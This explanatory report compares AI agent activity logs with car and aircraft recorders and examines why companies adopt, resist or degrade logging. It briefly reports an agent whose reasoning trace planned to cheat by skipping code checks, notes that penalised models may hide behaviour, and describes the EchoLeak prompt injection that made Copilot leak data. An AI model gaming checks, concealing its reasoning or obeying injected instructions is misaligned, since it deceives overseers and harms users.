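# Who will want AI agents to keep incriminating logs, and why

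## What agents, cars and aircraft record

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools, with limited human direction. Agents write research reports, develop software and buy things online. The developer is the company that builds the AI model or the agent product, such as a software firm that sells a customer-service agent. The deployer is the organisation or person that uses the agent for its own purposes, such as a shop that uses it to answer customers.

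The software around an AI agent can record everything that goes in and out as it happens. This record of inputs, outputs, tool calls and approvals is called an activity log. If someone keeps the log so that an outsider can later reconstruct and check what happened, it is an audit trail. These records can help explain a failure, and they can also become evidence against the company that kept them. Cars and aircraft have carried recorders with the same two uses for decades.

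### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop to say that a $180 coffee machine arrived broken. The shop's agent handles the message. The shop lets it refund up to $100 on its own, so this refund needs a member of staff to agree. The log can hold:

1. The instruction, meaning the customer's message and the system prompt, which is the standing text that the model receives with every conversation and which here contains the $100 limit.
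2. The data that the agent retrieved, such as the order record, the delivery date and the refund policy.
3. The model's output, sometimes with a reasoning trace, the working text that many models generate before they act.
4. The tool call, with the name of the refund tool and its arguments: order number, amount, card.
5. The human approval: which employee the software asked, what the screen showed, what the employee clicked and when.
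6. The result, either a confirmation from the payment service or an error code.
7. The version of the model and of the software around it.

Standard formats exist for much of this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a standard still in development for logging calls to AI models, has one field for the model that the caller requested and another for the model that generated the response. The names can differ. In the standard's example, the caller requests "gpt-4" and the response comes from "gpt-4-0613". OpenTelemetry also defines fields for a tool call's arguments, result and identifier.

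OpenTelemetry makes recording the system prompt and the incoming and outgoing messages opt-in. It warns that the messages are likely to contain personal data, and allows software to filter or truncate them. With the default settings, a log of model calls would show which model was used and how many tokens (fragments of words) it took in and produced, but nothing about a coffee machine. The fields for a model call also don't include one for human approval, so the shop has to record that somewhere else.

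No single company holds the whole list. The shop, as deployer, has the customer's message, the order record and the approval, and it probably wrote some of the system prompt. The developer has the history of changes to the model and whatever passed through the model on its own servers, perhaps including a reasoning trace that the shop never sees. If one firm builds the model and another builds the agent product, the developer's records are divided between them. The payment service is a tool provider, a company that runs a service the agent calls. It has its own records of the refund and of the state of the account before and after.

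Some facts may be available only from the user. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, mention the accounts and permissions that a user gave the agent, and the user's browser settings. They add that a log made of browser snapshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

The agent's summary of its work is separate from the log. At the end of the task, the agent might write that it refunded $180 after a manager agreed. The model generates that sentence, and it can be false. Ordinary software logs any approval or tool call when it happens, so those entries don't depend on the model's summary.

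Reasoning traces are harder to classify because they are solid evidence of what the model wrote as it worked, but weaker evidence of why it acted. They can be very revealing. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's trace contained a plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. They also cite research showing that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. Penalising a model for bad reasoning in its trace can also lead it to hide the behaviour.

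### What investigators need from the log

Ezell and colleagues work out what someone would need to explain an incident, which they define as an event involving the use of an agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. Their main recommendation is that developers and deployers store complete inputs and outputs by default, both for the model and for the scaffolding, the code that assembles prompts, filters text and passes calls to tools. Each entry should include a timestamp, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data, and an identifier for the model or component involved.

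They also ask developers and deployers to keep a change log for every new model version, covering the training data, the feedback, the learning methods and any changes to the scaffolding. For every tool, they ask developers to record what the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use (the contents of a shopping basket, for instance).

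Recording this much is useful because one harm can have several causes. Suppose the agent refunds $1,800 for the $180 machine. The system prompt could have been badly written, which Ezell and colleagues would call a system factor. The customer's message could have contained hidden instructions to hijack the agent, known as prompt injection, which they would call a contextual factor. Or the model could have misread the order, which they would call a "cognitive error", though they do not assume that models think as people do. The bank statement would look the same in each case, but the problem would need a different fix, and very often a different party would be at fault.

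Their worked example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot give up confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public advisories describe what happened, but they don't establish whether Copilot failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning traces and the documentation of Copilot's defences. They might also want to rerun the incident, which requires the complete inputs, the same model version and the same settings.

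Ezell and colleagues propose keeping all this for a default initial period, whose length they don't specify, and letting a company extend it if an investigation calls for it. They would allow longer storage where an agent helps with financial decisions, buys things through a user's accounts or handles weapons-related material. Their proposal follows Anthropic's 2025 practice of storing inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which they stored nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in those cases and suggest strict limits on who qualifies.

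The paper argues for these proposals by analogy with aviation and other safety-critical fields and by reasoning from its examples. It does not measure how often a fuller log would have changed an investigator's conclusion. It acknowledges obstacles, including storage costs, privacy law and companies' uncertainty about what liability they take on by documenting an incident, which can discourage them from documenting it thoroughly.

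### What the recorders in cars and aircraft save

An event data recorder (EDR) is a function in a car that saves a few seconds of data around a crash. Nearly all cars now have one, though the American regulation, *Event Data Recorders* (2023) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not require it. If a car has an EDR, it must record 15 items, including speed, accelerator position, brake use, whether the driver's belt was fastened and when the front airbags fired. The legal definition excludes sound and video.

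The EDR records speed, accelerator and brake twice a second and keeps the last five seconds in temporary memory, where new readings constantly replace old ones. The car saves these readings only if its velocity changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or if an airbag or similar one-use restraint deploys. After an airbag crash, the EDR must lock the data so that nothing can overwrite it. After a less severe impact, the manufacturer may let data from a later event replace the earlier data.

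Five seconds of data was often too short to capture what drivers did before crashing at intersections or running off the road. In 2024, NHTSA therefore decided to require 20 seconds at ten readings a second, or about 200 readings instead of ten. After carmakers objected to the original date, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) phases in the change between September 2028 and September 2031.

A flight data recorder (FDR) is a crash-protected device that stores an aircraft's instrument readings and control inputs. The US rule for airliners, eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, requires those built since late August 2002 to record 88 kinds of reading. These cover both commands and responses, such as the pilot's input to the pitch control and the position of the surface it moves. They also include whether the autopilot was on and in which mode. From these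 readings, an investigator can work out whether a pilot or the autopilot was flying, and whether the aircraft responded as it should.

An FDR records continuously from the start of the takeoff roll to the end of the landing roll, without needing a trigger. The airline must keep the data from the last 25 hours of operation. After a serious accident, it must remove the recorder and preserve the data for at least 60 days, or longer if investigators or the regulator ask.

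A cockpit voice recorder (CVR) is a crash-protected device that stores cockpit sound. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), a CVR's microphone usually sits overhead between the two pilots. It picks up their conversation, alarms, engine noise and the movement of the landing gear. The CVR also records radio traffic. Investigators use the recording to work out engine speed and the timing of events, and to judge whether the crew were tired, distracted or following procedure.

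The cockpit voice recorder (CVR) starts when the aircraft powers up and stops when it powers down or someone switches the recorder off. Once full, it records over its oldest audio. CVRs kept 30 minutes of audio when they were introduced in 1966, and later kept two hours. US airliners built since May 2025 must keep 25 hours.

A crash that cuts the power to a cockpit voice recorder (CVR) preserves the recording, but after a near miss the CVR keeps running and can record over it. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of its runway and passed over two aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious this was, the CVR had recorded over the approach. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which a CVR had overwritten its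 recording, and by January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more. An agent log that is kept for only 30 days has the same weakness. If nobody notices a mistaken refund for six weeks, the record of it will be gone.

| | EDR | FDR | CVR | Agent activity log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Speed, accelerator, brake, belt, airbags | Instrument readings, control inputs, autopilot modes | Speech, radio, cockpit sounds | Instructions, retrieved data, outputs, tool calls, approvals, results |
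| When it runs | While driving, in temporary memory | Takeoff roll to landing roll | Power-up to power-down | At each step, for the fields the company has switched on |
| How much it keeps | 5 seconds before a crash, rising to 20 | 25 hours | 2 hours, or 25 on new airliners | Whatever the company chooses, subject to any legal minimum |
| What saves it | A sudden change in velocity, or an airbag | The airline removes the recorder after an accident | Loss of power, or a crew member switching it off | Someone extends the storage period |

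An agent log is structured most like the data from a flight data recorder, because it sets commands beside results, but its content is closer to a cockpit voice recording because it is full of people's words. It can also contain the employer's written orders, which none of the three devices is built to capture. A car's event data recorder can show that a delivery driver was speeding, but it has no field for the manager who set the schedule. An agent's system prompt, if logged, may state exactly what the deployer wanted.

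### Three factors and three responses

Whether a company or worker wants such a record to exist depends largely on three factors. The first is ownership, which covers who installs the recorder, who holds the data and who may read it. The second is liability allocation, the rules and contracts that decide who pays for a harm. The third is evidentiary risk, the chance that someone will use the record against a person or company in court, in a disciplinary process or in public.

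A party can adopt, resist or degrade logging. A party that adopts it keeps a full record and can produce it. A party that resists it refuses to keep a record, or fights the rule that would require one. A party that degrades it keeps a record but reduces what the record can prove, by design, neglect or intent. For example, a shop that logs its agent's token counts and throws away the messages has a degraded log, even if it just never changed the default settings.

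## When a record helps its keeper and when it hurts

An incriminating record raises the expected liability or punishment of the party that keeps it, and an exculpatory record lowers it. "Expected" here means the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a company with a 2% chance of owing $5 million has an expected loss of $100,000.

Whether a log is incriminating depends on who keeps it, so the same log can incriminate one company and clear another. Suppose an accounting firm uses an agent to pay its clients' suppliers, and the agent sends $5 million of a client's money to a fraudster with a forged invoice. The log contains the system prompt, in which the firm told the agent to skip the identity check for suppliers it had paid before. The log hurts the firm, which is the deployer, and helps the developer, because the model followed its instructions. If the firm had required the check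 and the model had skipped it, the log would help the firm and hurt the developer.

The firm has to switch recording on before anything goes wrong, so it can't know whether the log will help or hurt it. It has only a rough idea of how often its own mistakes will cause the problem.

### A model of the decision

The model below is an illustration made for this report, with invented numbers. It covers one year and uses these quantities:

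- p is the probability of a serious incident, and L is the loss that someone will have to pay for.
- f is the probability that the keeper is at fault, given an incident.
- m is the probability that the keeper pays if there is no log. A court or insurer then has to decide from other evidence, such as bank statements, emails and testimony.
- S is the expected penalty for having no log when an incident occurs, such as a fine.
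- B is the value of the log in daily operations, for example in finding faults in the agent. C is the cost of storing and protecting it.

Assume that the log is accurate and that the other side can get hold of it. The keeper then pays only if it was at fault, and its expected payment is pfL. Without a log, the expected payment is p(mL + S). Keeping the log is worthwhile if the saving, together with the operating benefit and cost, comes to more than zero:

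B − C + p[(m − f)L + S] > 0

The difference m − f matters most. A log replaces an outsider's guess about fault with the facts, and the keeper gains if the facts are better for it than the guess.

Suppose p = 0.02, L = $5 million, m = 0.3, B − C = $10,000 and S = 0. Suppose also that the accounting firm's instructions cause 60% of incidents, the developer's model causes 20%, and the client's mistakes cause the rest. For simplicity, assume both companies face the same figures except for f.

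| | Accounting firm (f = 0.6) | Developer (f = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment without a log | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Expected payment with a log | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Operating benefit minus cost | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Net value of the log per year | −$20,000 | $20,000 |

The firm would rather have no log, but the developer would like one. With these numbers, the dividing line is f = 0.4. The firm would accept a log even at f = 0.6 if the expected penalty for not having one reached $1 million, because 2% of $1 million covers the $20,000 shortfall. A $2 million penalty that courts imposed half the time would have the same effect.

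The firm would also keep the log if it expected fewer than about one incident every 150 years, because the $10,000 operating benefit would then exceed the added liability. A company that underestimates its risk can therefore choose to keep a log and later regret it.

If the law makes the keeper pay for every incident regardless of fault, the log can't change what the keeper owes the victim. The term with L disappears, and the decision depends on the operating benefit, the cost and the penalty. The log might still help the keeper recover the money from someone else.

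The model treats L as fixed, although a log that shows managers ignoring a warning could increase the damages. It ignores bad publicity, settlements and the use of the log in unrelated disputes. It also assumes that the keeper decides purely by calculation, which many companies do not. Most importantly, it assumes that p and f stay the same whether or not anyone is recording. Both could fall if people take more care because a log exists.

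### Does being recorded make people more careful?

Researchers in a Dutch field trial compared accidents in vehicle fleets before and after recorders were installed, with at least a year of data for each period. The trial covered 840 vehicles, 270 of them with recorders. *Black box study shows a reduction in the number of accidents* (1997), from the Dutch road safety research institute SWOV, reports that recorders reduced accidents by an estimated 20% across the fleets, with wide confidence intervals. Fleet owners had volunteered and paid for the recorders themselves, so they may have been unusually interested in safety.

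Employers in the trial could confront drivers with the data, which seems to matter a lot. The European Commission's *Black boxes/ in-vehicle data recorders* also reports a 20% reduction for trucks and vans, possibly from the same research, and attributes it to drivers knowing that someone could detect their violations. In a later overview, SWOV cites a 2005 finding of a 20% reduction for lorry drivers and none for young drivers, who faced no consequences. SWOV says event data recorders have an indirect effect, by helping people understand crashes, but considers it unproven that they change how anyone drives, even where a driver could face prosecution.

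An American truck trial shows the difference between recording and acting on the recording. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration funded a 17-week test of a video recorder in two fleets. For the first four weeks, the device recorded risky events with its warning light for drivers turned off. Managers then began using the recordings to counsel drivers. Heavy Duty Trucking (2009) reported that risky events fell by 52.2% in one fleet and 37% in the other. The recorder was running in both periods, so its presence alone can't explain the fall. However, the trial measured risky events, and crashes may not fall in the same proportion.

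Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024), in *Monitoring in Small Firms*, ran a cleaner test in Kenya. They installed tracking devices in 255 minibuses (UC Santa Cruz, 2024) and randomly chose which owners could see the data. Owners with access changed their contracts with drivers to encourage more work and less risk. In an earlier version of the research, *Monitoring in Target Contracts*, Kelley, Lane and Schoenholzer (2020) reported that these owners demanded less money from their drivers in return. The drivers worked longer and cut back on the kinds of risky driving that led to repairs, while costs fell and profits rose.

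The Kenyan drivers also illustrate the term m − f. Schönholzer told UC Santa Cruz that careful drivers often struggled to convince owners they had done their job properly, because other drivers had behaved so badly. A careful driver with a suspicious employer has a low f and a high m, and so has good reason to want a tracker.

Other results are weaker. In a randomised trial in Georgia, researchers told minibus drivers that they were being monitored. CRRC Georgia's *Safer Transit Options for Passengers* (2024) concludes only that monitoring "might make them drive a bit safer". A review by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2019) found too little research, and too many weak methods, for a consensus that in-vehicle recorders improve safety.

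Recording can also reduce one danger while increasing another. The US government requires many truck drivers to use electronic logging devices, which record their working hours, and predicted in 2015 that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes a year. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller report in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* that the worst violations of the limits on hours fell by about 36%, and by more than 50% once the regulator enforced the rule strictly. But according to Heavy Duty Trucking, they found that accidents rose 11.6% for independent owner-operators and 9% for carriers with two to 20 trucks. When a device records their hours, drivers paid by distance have a reason to hurry. In University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, the researchers attribute the increase to drivers speeding to cover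 more miles in their permitted hours.

Similarly, if a company logs whether an employee approved each payment an agent makes, employees may approve every payment without much thought.

Suppose the log improved behaviour enough to cut the accounting firm's incidents by 20%, as in the Dutch trial. The firm's expected payment with the log would fall from $60,000 to $48,000, and the log would cost $8,000 a year net instead of $20,000. If staff also wrote better instructions, so that the firm was at fault in 50% of incidents rather than 60%, the log would break even. The vehicle trials suggest that to get these improvements, the firm would have to read its logs regularly and act on them, rather than open them only when a client sues.

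### The argument that silence gives the game away

The model also treats m, the chance of paying without a log, as fixed. In practice, m depends on what a court or customer concludes when a company produces no log. Economists have a well-known argument, called unravelling, that this conclusion should be harsh and that companies will therefore disclose almost everything voluntarily.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller who knows how many apples are in a box that can hold up to 100. The seller may say nothing or make a vague statement, but may not lie. If the seller labels the box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is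 empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

The argument needs several premises:

1. The holder has the information.
2. The audience knows that the holder has it.
3. The holder can withhold information but can't get away with a false statement.
4. Disclosing the information and checking it cost nothing.
5. The audience understands the holder's motives and draws the worst conclusion consistent with what the holder disclosed.

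Suppose ten deployers each have a log of a separate incident, and the logs show that they bear 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the blame. A court assigns each deployer that withholds its log the average blame of all those that withhold. If all ten withhold, the average is 55%, so the five deployers with 10% to 50% of the blame produce their logs. The average for the remaining five is 80%, so the deployers at 60% and 70% produce theirs. That raises the average to 90%, and the deployer at 80% does the same. The last two average 95%, so the deployer at 90% also produces its log. Only the deployer at 100% is left, and the court assigns it full blame whether or not it produces its log.

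Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* with a salesman who can report or conceal several pieces of data about a product. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is full disclosure. Milgrom called such situations persuasion games and suggested that they could also model courtroom battles.

If courts worked this way, a company that withheld its log would gain nothing, and the law would hardly need to penalise it. Grossman similarly concluded that when sellers can't lie and buyers can check their claims cheaply, a duty to disclose adds little to a law against fraud. Grossman also argued that a full warranty could replace disclosure for qualities that are too expensive to describe or check. A developer in that position could promise to pay for certain failures instead of opening its records.

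### Where unravelling stops

Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) make explicit the second premise, that the manager always has information and the market knows it. Of the premises, this one fits agent logs worst. A deployer may have no useful log just because nobody changed the default settings, and a court that sees no log can't easily tell this deployer from one that is hiding something.

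*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. Economists associate the paper with the explanation that investors don't know whether a manager has a forecast. Some managers are silent because they have nothing to disclose, and investors can't tell them apart from managers who are withholding bad news.

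In Milgrom's 1981 model, the buyer can in effect verify a salesman's statement that "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom suggested studying the case where the buyer can't verify how much the salesman knows, but did not pursue it.

The effect can be large. Suppose deployers' shares of the blame range evenly from zero to 100%, and half of all deployers have no log. The court again charges everyone who is silent the average for the silent group. That average settles at about 59%, so the 41% of deployers with logs showing more than that do better by withholding them. About 71% of the silent group have no log and an average blame of 50%, while the other 29% are hiding logs that show an average of 79%, which gives the overall average of 59%. Even if only one deployer in ten had no log, 24% of the others would withhold theirs.

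This hurts deployers without logs, who are charged 59% when their true average is 50%. They would like to prove that they aren't hiding any logs. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) assumes that firms can't prove this kind of thing, because a private auditor has no reliable way to establish that a company doesn't possess some piece of information. In the paper's model, firms with bad news about a product ride "on the coattails" of firms that never investigated.

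Unravelling can also fail for other reasons. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) points to cases in which the holder doesn't know what its audience wants. An agent log can reach several audiences with different interests. For example, the entry that proves to an insurer that an employee checked a payment may also prove to a privacy regulator that the employee read a client's medical bills. Volume is another difficulty, since a year of agent activity may run to millions of entries. In one version of Milgrom's game, the buyer can take in only a limited number of observations, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer knows this and assumes that the rest are no better, but never sees them.

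### When a duty to disclose leads to less information

Polinsky and Shavell show that requiring companies to disclose whatever information they have can backfire. In their model, a firm doesn't know how dangerous its product is but can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm can advertise good findings and withhold bad ones. Mandatory disclosure forces it to reveal both, which makes the information worth less to the firm, so fewer firms pay to get it.

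Lecture notes from Kellogg School of Management illustrate the point with two types of product. Suppose, with invented prices, that a good product is worth $100 and a bad one nothing, that half of products are good, and that half of sellers know which they have. Under mandatory disclosure, an informed seller gets $100 or nothing, an average of $50. An uninformed seller also gets $50, so there is no reason to find out. Under voluntary disclosure, buyers offer silent sellers about $33. An informed seller gets $100 for a good product and $33 for a bad one, an average of about $67, so finding out is worth about $33.

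In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms gain something from information even when they must disclose it, because they can adjust their prices to the risk they discover, but they gain more when they can keep what they learn to themselves.

The accounting firm is in much the same position. Suppose it could keep a log and produce it only when it helped. When the firm was at fault, it would hide the log and pay 30% of the time, the same as a firm with no log. When it was not at fault, it would produce the log and pay nothing. Its expected payment would be $18,000, compared with $30,000 for a firm with no log. The $12,000 saving and the $10,000 operating benefit would make the log worth $22,000 a year. If the other side can demand the log, it instead costs the firm $20,000 a year. This assumes that courts don't become more suspicious of firms without logs, and that a guilty firm is no more likely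 than an innocent one to lose without a log. Both assumptions raise the estimated value of the secret log, but the $42,000 gap between the two cases is wide.

So a rule that gives outsiders access to logs, without requiring companies to make them, gives some companies a reason to stop recording. Polinsky and Shavell leave open whether disclosure duties are good or bad overall. These duties help customers choose better by showing them bad news, but they can also lead fewer firms to investigate, which leaves customers less informed. Either effect can be larger, and they found no simple test for which it will be.

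Polinsky and Shavell's result depends on the liability rule. If firms must compensate customers regardless of fault, customers don't need to know the risk when they buy, and mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same outcome. This changes if customers can prevent harm by using the product carefully, because the firm then wants to warn them even when the news is bad. If firms pay only when they are negligent, the original problem returns. But firms in the model respond to negligence law by always taking proper care, so they never have to pay. The model therefore has no disputes about who was at fault, and those disputes are where an agent log would mostly be used. The incentive to avoid learning bad news carries over to agents fairly well, but the findings on social welfare carry over less well because they are about shoppers choosing products.

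They also note that if governments could perfectly regulate how firms gather information, mandatory disclosure would be the better rule. In practice, such regulation has gaps. American manufacturers must test a bicycle's brakes for a 150-pound rider, but they don't have to test them for a heavier one or test how long the brake cables last. Similarly, if the law listed the fields a log must contain, companies would have to record those fields but could decide whether recording anything else was in their interest.

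### Destroying a record, or never making it

*Evidence Tampering* (Sanchirico 2004) applies this kind of reasoning to lawsuits. It defines tampering broadly to include preventing a document's creation as well as shredding, forgery and lying under oath, though the law does not punish all of these. Sanchirico also warns that nobody knows how common tampering is. Lawyers and scholars widely believe it is rampant, but the statistics they cite are unreliable. A follow-up, *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico 2004), criticizes theories of law enforcement for concentrating on what the state does to catch offenders and largely ignoring what offenders do to avoid being caught.

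A company that wants to destroy evidence has a reason to wait, because records are useful. A pricing memo helps managers plan and coordinate, and the company loses that help if it never writes the memo or shreds it right after the meeting. Some scholars therefore expect companies to keep such documents until a lawsuit arrives and then destroy them.

Sanchirico doubts that destroying records late is really easier. By then there may be copies in employees' own files or on distant computers. The financier Ivan Boesky ordered the destruction of ledgers that recorded a secret agreement, not knowing that a secretary had copied them. Late destruction also leaves new traces, including witnesses who remember it, so the surest way to keep a document out of court is never to create it.

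Companies keep creating documents partly because they need them and partly because they can't tell which ones will matter. Sanchirico illustrates this with a defendant whose bad conduct may leave up to 20 pieces of evidence. If a plaintiff could win only with one particular piece, the defendant could behave badly and destroy that piece. If any ten of the 20 were enough, the defendant might have to destroy 11, and behaving well could be the easier way to avoid liability. A company that destroys papers years in advance may also throw away the one that would have provided an innocent explanation for its conduct.

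Before a lawsuit is likely, people are less sure which records will hurt them, and that uncertainty discourages some destruction. Once a plaintiff has filed a complaint, the defendant has a much better idea of what to destroy and is more tempted to destroy it. For Sanchirico, this helps explain why the law concentrates on destruction when a lawsuit is under way or clearly coming.

With agents, part of this protection remains. If the accounting firm deleted its log, the bank would still have a record of the payment, and the developer might have the model's outputs. But uncertainty about which records will matter is less of an obstacle for the firm. It can use one setting to stop recording all messages for every client, years before any dispute, so it doesn't have to pick out the dangerous ones or delete anything.

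If a firm doesn't keep the messages an agent read and wrote, its engineers will have trouble working out why the agent paid the wrong supplier, and the firm may go on making the same mistake. In the worked example, recording adds $30,000 a year to the firm's expected liability. If there is no penalty for a missing log and recording doesn't change anyone's behaviour, the firm will keep the messages only if they are worth more than that to its own staff, after storage costs.

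## Ownership: who installs a recorder, who holds the data and who may read it

The accounting firm in the last section could turn its own recording on or off. A driver usually can't do that with a car's event data recorder (EDR), even though the driver may own the car. To "own" a recorder can mean having any of four powers:

1. Installation: deciding that the recorder will exist and what it will save.
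2. Possession: physically holding the device or server that stores the data.
3. Title: the legal right to the data, including the right to refuse other people access.
4. Access: having the tools, passwords and knowledge to turn the stored data into something readable.

A car's manufacturer decides whether to install an event data recorder (EDR), and the buyer possesses the EDR because it is inside the car. Legal ownership of the data was unsettled in much of the United States until 2015, and in the 1990s reading the data usually required the manufacturer's help. The EDR records the driver's speed and braking, but a driver who has borrowed the car or drives it for an employer may have no power to install the recorder, possess it, own its data or read the data.

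This division made it easier for EDRs to spread. Manufacturers put a device that could show a driver was speeding into nearly every new American car without a law requiring it, and they didn't have to ask drivers.

### How EDRs spread without a mandate

General Motors (GM) first offered airbags as an option on some 1974 models, and those cars already had a basic recorder. *Recording Automotive Crash Event Data* (Chidester, Hinch and colleagues, 1999), written by two employees of GM and two of the road safety regulator NHTSA, explains how the recorder developed. In the 1974 cars, fuses showed whether the system had ordered the airbags to deploy, and the device stored roughly how long the car had run with its airbag warning light on.

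From 1994, a single electronic module controlled when the airbags fired and recorded the car's change in velocity during the crash and whether the driver was wearing a seat belt. Some 1999 models also recorded vehicle speed, engine speed, throttle position and brake use for the five seconds before impact.

At first, outsiders could read EDR data only with the manufacturers' help. NHTSA's investigators first used an EDR in 1991, with GM's cooperation, and by 1997 they had read only about 40 EDRs, working with manufacturers. In 2000 the company Vetronix began selling a retrieval tool. By 2006 NHTSA had EDR files from about 2,700 crashes.

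NHTSA estimated that 64% of 2005 cars and other light vehicles had some ability to record. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Event Data Recorders* (2019) reports that 99.6% of the 2017 models sold had an event data recorder that met the federal standard. The increase was probably larger than the difference between these figures, because the 2005 estimate included devices that recorded very little.

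### Why manufacturers installed them

One explanation is that EDRs were a cheap by-product of airbags. The airbag module already measured deceleration and received signals from other parts of the car, so a manufacturer mostly needed to add memory and software. GM's typical 1999 module had just 512 bytes of writable permanent memory. In 2006 NHTSA put the cost of meeting its new standard at no more than 17 cents for a car that already had an EDR. Its industry-wide totals imply about $1.65 for a car that didn't.

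But low cost can't be the whole explanation. NHTSA expected about 85% of 2010 models to have EDRs, and most of the models without them to be built in Germany or Korea. Those cars had airbags too, so some manufacturers could have recorded crashes cheaply but chose not to.

EDRs were also useful to engineers. Chidester and colleagues describe a type of car whose airbags occasionally went off unexpectedly. Inspectors found little or no damage, and the only clue was a weak link with gravel roads. The stored data showed that the module had triggered the airbags after jolts lasting 20 milliseconds or less, with a total change in velocity below 7 mph. In a typical deployment, the change builds up over 70 to 120 milliseconds and reaches at least 12 mph. After laboratory tests and simulations, the engineers concluded that small stones hitting the underside of the car were setting off the airbags,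 and they made the sensor less sensitive to these impacts.

Data from the recorders also corrected official crash statistics. In one case, a 1998 Chevrolet Malibu ran under the back of a parked truck. NHTSA's usual method, which estimates the change in velocity from the damage, gave 23 mph, while the EDR recorded about 50 mph.

The third explanation is that manufacturers wanted to defend themselves against claims. Chidester and colleagues list "alleged defects & litigation" and unintended acceleration in their table of uses. If a customer says that a car sped up by itself, the manufacturer would want to know which pedal the customer was pressing.

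Engineering value best explains why recording began, since the 1974 fuses couldn't record how anyone drove. Defence against claims is more plausible as a reason for adding throttle and brake data in 1999, because those readings are of little use in judging whether an airbag worked properly. But they are also useful for research on avoiding crashes, so the timing doesn't prove what GM intended.

### The 2006 rule and the fight over it

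In the late 1990s NHTSA rejected requests from two private citizens to make EDRs compulsory. In 2001 Ricardo Martinez, a former head of the agency who then ran the company Safety Intelligence Systems, made the same request. In 2004 NHTSA proposed a compromise under which manufacturers could still decide whether to install an EDR, but any EDR they installed would have to save a standard set of data in a standard format. The agency received more than 100 comments, and the manufacturers disagreed with each other.

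GM asked for a mandate covering all passenger cars and light trucks up to 8,500 pounds. It also asked NHTSA to ban switches that could turn an EDR off. GM argued that a mandate would ensure every car captured the key crash data, and would remove any incentive to take EDRs out or delay introducing them. The consumer group Public Citizen, the car dealers' association and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wanted a mandate too.

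GM may also have had commercial reasons, although it didn't give any. Only GM and Toyota sold cars whose pre-crash data an outsider could download with a commercial tool. A mandate would have put most of the new costs on GM's competitors, and GM's cars would no longer have been among the few carrying that kind of evidence. GM wanted every car to have an EDR, but it told NHTSA that the list of required data was too long and that recording it all could interfere with the module's main job of firing the airbags.

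DaimlerChrysler and Toyota wanted installation to stay voluntary. DaimlerChrysler warned that NHTSA's draft would in practice make it compulsory, and Siemens, a supplier, called the proposal "semi-compulsory". DaimlerChrysler said the draft's definition of an EDR referred to the module that controls airbags and other restraints, which every light vehicle has. The definition also covered anything that recorded "any vehicle or occupant-based data" just before or during a crash. Porsche pointed out that an airbag controller might store a few facts at the moment of impact, such as whether the seat belt was fastened. Under the draft, that would make the car "equipped", and the manufacturer would have to add everything else on the list.

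Ford objected that if the rule applied only to cars with EDRs, a company could avoid it by removing them. Ford said it had tried and failed to write a definition that kept the rule truly voluntary without rewarding removal or delay. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurers' association and Children's Hospital of Philadelphia also expected the draft to discourage installation. Subaru said it would probably remove all data recording rather than risk breaking the rule as drafted. Polinsky and Shavell found the same problem with mandatory disclosure.

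NHTSA disagreed that manufacturers would remove EDRs. About two-thirds of new vehicles already had them, which NHTSA considered strong evidence that manufacturers had good reasons to install them. It said that services such as GM's OnStar, which can call for help after a crash, gave them another reason. A mandate would also have required adding a databus, the network that carries signals between a car's electronic parts, to some cheap cars. NHTSA added that a gradual approach would leave more time to deal with drivers' worries about who owned and used the data.

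But NHTSA also made the rule easier to comply with. It cut the number of items that every EDR had to record from 18 to 15 and gave manufacturers two more years to prepare. It also narrowed the definition to devices that record a series of readings over time, such as speed in the seconds before a crash, for later retrieval. A controller that stored only isolated facts no longer counted. This addressed Porsche's concern, but it left manufacturers free to keep a minimal record outside the rule. Injury Sciences, a company that commented on the draft, had wanted the definition to cover any speed or collision data stored anywhere in the car, so that manufacturers couldn't escape the rule by moving the data to another module.

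NHTSA neither banned off switches, as GM wanted, nor required them, as some drivers wanted. It said switches could reduce the benefits of EDRs. It also said there were "no benefits associated with not having an EDR", in reply to a suggestion that buyers should be able to decline one altogether. That may be true for road safety, but a driver who was speeding can benefit if the car kept no record of it.

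### Who could read the data after 2006

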